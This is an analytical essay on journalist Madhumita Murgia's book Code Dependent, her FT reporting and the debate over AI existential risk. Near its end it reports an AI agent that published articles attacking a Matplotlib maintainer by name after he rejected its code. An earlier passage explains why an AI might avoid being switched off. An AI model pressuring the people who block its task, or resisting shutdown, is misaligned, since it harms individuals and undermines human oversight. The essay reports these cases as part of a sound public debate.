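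China is Murgia's example of AI used across a whole country. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people for officers to investigate for such things as using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to someone else. Some of those people were then detained. Such rules don't require sophisticated software. They did so much damage because officers could question or detain people based on them, and because a Uyghur family had far less protection from the police than the Sardjoes.

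### Tuberculosis in Maharashtra

Murgia's account of medicine is more hopeful. In rural Maharashtra, in western India, Dr Ashita Singh tests software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). Her clinic serves about a million people, most of them from an indigenous community. Murgia told Hendrix that a cheap tool could quickly pick out those who most need care.

Murgia says the software can "diagnose" TB from an image, but clinics usually use it to decide who should have a further test. It gives each X-ray a score, and the clinic chooses a cut-off. People whose X-rays score above it have their sputum tested for the bacteria. With a lower cut-off, clinics find more cases but also send more healthy people for tests.

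Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five such products on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, in *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*. All five did better than the radiologists. When set to catch 90 per cent of cases, qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, correctly cleared about 74 per cent of people without TB. If 150 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would send 135 of them for a test, along with about 221 people without it, and would miss 15. The clinic would need about 356 tests instead of 1,000. In 2024 Qin and colleagues compared 12 products on X-rays from a South African survey and found that suitable cut-offs differed greatly between them, so a clinic can't safely copy another's settings.

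Murgia worries about a "two class system" in which richer patients see doctors and everyone else gets a more error-prone machine. The Dhaka results suggest that the machine need not be worse than a doctor at this one task. Her worry applies better to what follows a positive result, when the patient still needs a doctor, drugs and months of treatment. If health services buy software instead of providing that care, poorer patients will get a quick result but little treatment.

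### Obermeyer's knees

Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, studied why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. This difference has led some doctors to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), including Obermeyer, tested this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, using data on 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at risk of it. They trained software to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, rather than to copy the radiologists' grades. They then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with the same severity score. It shrank by 9 per cent with the radiologists' grades and by 43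 per cent with the software's scores.

Murgia's summary to Hendrix gets the main result right, but she said the software was better than doctors at predicting pain in African Americans, when the radiologists had graded visible damage on a standard scale and had not tried to predict pain. She also said researchers could now work out what is "biologically different" about Black patients' knees, but the study gives no reason to think Black people have a different kind of knee. It suggests that the standard scale misses some painful damage, and that Black patients have more of the damage it misses. More than half of the gap in pain remained unexplained, so stress and other causes outside the knee may still matter.

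### The book's reception and its method

Favourable reviewers mostly admired the reporting. Hendrix quotes the Times of India as calling the book "a globe-trotting work of reportage", and the technology writer Chris Stokel-Walker called it "essential reading". NZ Herald found it "wide-ranging and mildly terrifying". Oldfield also found the case studies compelling, but complained that Murgia never justifies her choice of them, doesn't define "algorithm" and makes technical mistakes.

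The definition of "algorithm" matters in the Amsterdam case. Under the Dutch register's definition, even a count of arrests is an algorithm, and in that sense an algorithm did produce the whole list. But most readers who see "algorithm" alongside "machine learning" will imagine software making predictions about every boy. Oldfield also asks why an algorithm hiring and firing people is different from a person doing it. For the Top400, the difference seems to have been small, since boys listed under the fixed criteria got the same police attention as those listed because of their score.

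The charge of technical error is harder to assess, because Oldfield calls the description of machine-learning models on page 9 incorrect but does not explain the mistake. She is more specific in objecting that an algorithm can be biased for reasons other than poor data, and Obermeyer's study supports this. The choice of what to predict made the difference there. Software trained on the radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook the same damage, however good the X-rays were.

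Oldfield sees a double standard on consent, because Murgia treats the use of people's faces as an invasion of privacy but does not ask about consent for X-rays. This objection is weak for the knee study, because its patients had volunteered for research, while the people in the face datasets Murgia investigated in 2019 had not known they were in them. But a patient in Maharashtra who agrees to a scan for a diagnosis has not necessarily agreed to let a company keep it to improve its product, and Murgia should have asked about that. Oldfield is less convincing when she says that Murgia avoids discussing the good and bad sides of a technology together, because the tuberculosis chapter covers both.

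The choice of cases matters most when Murgia generalises. She told Patel that in "most of the examples" she looked at, a well-meant system ended up doing harm, and told Hendrix that her stories apply "globally". But she chose the examples herself, partly because something had happened to the people in them. If she had chosen a dozen clinics like Singh's, most of her examples would have been encouraging. A study of how often risk scoring harms families would have to start from everyone a system had scored, including those who noticed nothing.

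The stories show clearly how harm reaches a person. Nobody could have learned from the Top400's selection criteria that a mother would fetch her son from a police station at night. But a witness sees only part of the process. Although Sardjoe knew who came to her door, it took Jansen's documents and the mayor's letter to show how many boys had been picked using the score.

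## Reporting on AI companies and the argument over existential risk, 2023 to 2026

Murgia became the FT's first AI editor around the time she submitted the manuscript of *Code Dependent*, and the job brought her much closer to the companies that build AI. Press Gazette reported that she would write about the business, policy and science of AI and share her expertise with other reporters, especially in San Francisco. She told Hendrix that she and two colleagues, Richard Waters and John Thornhill, had followed AI for years and hoped to be "the rational voices" once everyone else took an interest. She also helped correspondents around the world decide which local AI stories to cover.

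In November 2026 the Financial Times promoted Murgia to tech and AI news editor (Roush, 2026, *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*). She now oversees its technology and AI news worldwide, so her judgment about which harms deserve attention affects other reporters' work as well as her own.

### Explaining and testing the models

PEW Literary records that Murgia's stories on generative AI won her a UK Press Award in 2024. One of the best known, *Generative AI exists because of the transformer* (2023), is an illustrated guide she made with the FT's visual journalists. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list according to the other tokens, giving most weight to those most relevant to its meaning. In "the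 river burst its bank", the word "river" shifts the numbers for "bank" away from money and towards water. From the adjusted numbers, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true, so a chatbot can write fluent sentences that are false.

In *OpenAI's red team* (April 2023), Murgia described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before releasing it. The company had hired about 50 outside academics and other experts to red-team the model, which means deliberately looking for ways it could fail or be misused. The FT spoke to more than a dozen of them. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, looked into whether the model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Boru Gollo, a Kenyan lawyer, found that it sometimes gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Most of those interviewed earned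 about $100 an hour, roughly 70 times what the lowest-paid labellers on OpenAI's Kenyan contract took home. The testers looked for possible catastrophes and everyday discrimination in the same exercise, so the two concerns did not compete, at least at this stage.

### The companies' leaders and their critics

In November 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Murgia that he hoped to get more money from Microsoft to pay for the computing power needed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Four days after the FT published the interview, OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, opposed the decision.

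That month Murgia and Thornhill also began *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series of their Financial Times podcast, Tech Tonic. They asked how close companies were to human-level AI and whether "superintelligent" AI, which would far surpass people, might threaten humanity's existence. In the first episode Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, explained why he was worried, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained why he wasn't. LeCun had told the FT that debating existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. The third guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for more than two decades.

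In the second episode, "The Utopians", the Financial Times asked why companies that worried about human-level AI were building it anyway. Its guests included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known critics of the industry's claims. A later episode, on the futurist ideas behind the industry, featured Timnit Gebru, who founded an institute for AI research independent of big technology companies. Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI.

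These are the guests' opinions, not necessarily Murgia's. LeCun, Bender and Gebru all reject the warnings, LeCun mainly because he thinks today's systems are too limited, and Bender and Gebru largely because they think the warnings serve the companies. The series also gave a good deal of time to people who fear extinction, more than one might expect from a journalist who complained the following year that the subject gets too much attention.

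Her later work deals more with company strategy. In 2026 she was a guest on a Tech Tonic episode about Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The FT's recommended reading for the episode included a story in which Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, warned that investment in AI looked "bubble-like". That July she reported that DeepMind had dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins; Arthur (2026) quotes the story in *Start Up No.2718*. Most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other projects over the past year, and almost a quarter had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that AlphaFold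 had largely done what DeepMind built it to do and outside researchers were already continuing the work. The story was therefore better evidence of a change in Google's priorities than of a loss to biology.

Murgia doesn't set out a new view of her own about extinction in any of this reporting, so the interviews she gave about the book in 2024 are still the best guide to her position.

### What Murgia says about extinction

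Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it might happen. In the first, people cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for example by using AI to make a biological weapon. In the second, the AI itself pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. It is hard to specify what we want a machine to do, and a machine with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterward. If it were also much better than people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to stop it.

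In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that put existential risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Murgia complained to Hendrix that people had become "much more comfortable" discussing this risk than asking how AI was already failing and whom it was harming. She called herself a "realist", neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

In that complaint, Murgia clearly claims that present-day harms are neglected. "We're avoiding that conversation," she said of accountability for existing systems. The complaint is also easily read as claiming that talk of extinction causes the neglect and that extinction is unlikely, but it is less clear that she makes those claims.

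She comes close to the second, since she said that people were talking about a far future "instead". But she attributed this to a tendency among the technology's creators to overlook "messy human issues" and look beyond them. If she is right, the talk of extinction and the neglect of those issues have the same cause, and less of the talk would not necessarily bring more attention to people like Diana Sardjoe in Amsterdam.

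She did not argue for the third claim. Calling extinction a matter for the "far future" suggests that it can wait, but she did not estimate when it might happen or how likely it was. Showing that it is unlikely would not be enough. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

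### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The obvious reply to Murgia is that people can worry about both AI's present harms and existential risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case in general terms. The argument is strongest where the same measure would help with both problems. A law that required companies to test their systems, allow outside inspections and report serious failures would help against both a biased medical program and a system that evades control.

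Swoboda and colleagues break the opposing argument into steps. It holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct attention to the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects then supposedly draw attention away from current harms. The paper finds most of these links unsupported. ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment more simply, for instance, and executives had influence long before anyone worried about superintelligence. It does accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of a dataset may do nothing to prevent a takeover. (One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the reasoning can be judged without relying on that.)

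The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes in the first experiment, the likelihood and importance of those outcomes in the second, and all of these in the third.

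The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophe. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of those harms' expected impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

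Reading about extinction doesn't seem to stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. Murgia's "we" also doesn't describe the public well, because most people were already more worried about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that harms closer to everyday life, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raised more concern.

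But a participant could give every risk a ten, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

At the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with harms to society such as discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper also argues, much as Murgia does, that wealthy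 people in the global North can worry about future suffering while ignoring what is happening to people elsewhere.

The pattern was different in the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit began, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. The FT reported in March 2023 that big technology companies were cutting their AI ethics staff. The statement on extinction came two months later, so it cannot have caused those cuts.

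Talk of existential risk may therefore distract from present harms, as it perhaps did at Bletchley, but there is little evidence that it generally does. Murgia's first claim doesn't depend on this, because the families on Amsterdam's list already had no right of appeal in 2016, years before extinction was discussed at summits.

### When an agent turned on a volunteer

A case from February 2026 is hard to assign to either side of this argument. An AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks without a person directing each step, submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. When he did not change his mind, it published another, which OSnews describes as a lament about discrimination against AI. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute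 using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and later apologised. The agent was still active online at that point, according to Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

This is the kind of harm Murgia writes about. It happened to an identifiable person who had not agreed to deal with the system and at first did not know whom to complain to, because the agent's operator came forward only later and anonymously. It is also a small example of what worries people like Bengio, since a person got in the way of a system's task and the system put pressure on him. The system may have been imitating the many angry blog posts in its training data rather than acting out of resentment, and OSnews dismisses it as "just fancy autocomplete". Whatever the explanation, Shambaugh had the same problem, and it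 would have helped if he could have found out the operator's name and if there had been a limit on what the agent could publish without the operator's approval.

### AI's reasoning and the case for accountability

In a July 2024 podcast with Patel, Murgia said that AI was a good starting point but was "never going to be as good as the best of us". She argued that the best consultants and journalists make surprising connections, which she described as "human reasoning and creativity that AI just doesn't have".

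That has turned out to be wrong in mathematics. By 2026 AI systems had solved a string of open problems, including some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Many of these results came from general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training. The models often reused known techniques, but they were producing logical arguments that until recently only mathematicians could. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems around a day job, thought he was still better than AI but might not be for long, so if he wanted to finish his projects himself, he should do it then.

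Mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked. Murgia's best stories depended partly on persuading people to talk to her, which is a different skill. She may still be right about much of journalism, but she can't base that view on the claim that machines generally lack reasoning.

Most of her case for accountability still holds despite this. She told Patel that AI systems are "bound to go wrong" because they are statistical, and asked who would be "holding the pen" when they did. That argument gets weaker if they make fewer mistakes. But a person who loses a benefit or a job needs to know who made the decision and how to challenge it, even if the system is usually right. Better reasoning could also make supervision harder, since an official who knows that the software normally outperforms people will be reluctant to overrule it. However, the assumption that a human expert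 will catch the error does depend on her view of AI's limits.

### Ten questions and the Rome Call

*Code Dependent* closes with ten questions for anyone building, buying or living with AI. Murgia told Hendrix that she got the idea from her husband, a quantum physicist, who had described the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions a working quantum computer must meet. Several questions come directly from her reporting: what a fair wage is for data labellers, who oversees a system that helps decide who gets bail or extra hospital care, and whether someone who thinks the outcome is wrong can appeal to a human. Another is whether the people introducing a system can be sure it meets the standards they would apply to any other device. If they can't, she sees no reason to use it where a mistake could change someone's life, though she is relaxed about using AI to summarise a meeting.

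The right of appeal is the most practical of these, because an authority could grant it without understanding how the software works. It would have helped the Amsterdam families regardless of whether a score or a count of arrests had put their sons on the list. But it only works if the person hearing the appeal has the time and power to reverse the decision.

Another question is how to pay the writers, actors and musicians whose work companies have used as training data, "largely for free", as Murgia put it. Her employer, the FT, adopted one answer in April 2024, when it signed a licensing deal with OpenAI. The deal lets ChatGPT show attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, and lets OpenAI use the paper's journalism to improve its models. The companies did not disclose the price. The deal gives the FT a commercial interest in a company that Murgia covers. Licensing also suits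 publishers with large archives and good lawyers, who have bargaining power that a freelance illustrator lacks. Companies have much less reason to pay anyone wherever the law allows them to train on copyrighted work without permission.

Murgia ends the book at the Vatican, a choice she says puzzled some reviewers. She went there in January 2023 for a meeting at which Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched this declaration in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and a United Nations agency. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, helped shape it. Its signatories promise that AI will be transparent, inclusive, impartial, reliable and secure, and that someone will always be responsible for what it does.

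The Call is voluntary, and nobody can use it to make a company reveal how a system reached a decision or compensate a person it has harmed. Murgia was more interested in what the religious leaders had to say about power. A rabbi she walked with told her that religious communities had made huge mistakes over the centuries, largely because power had corrupted them. She thought a few technology companies were now in a similar position, so powerful that even governments struggled to restrain them.
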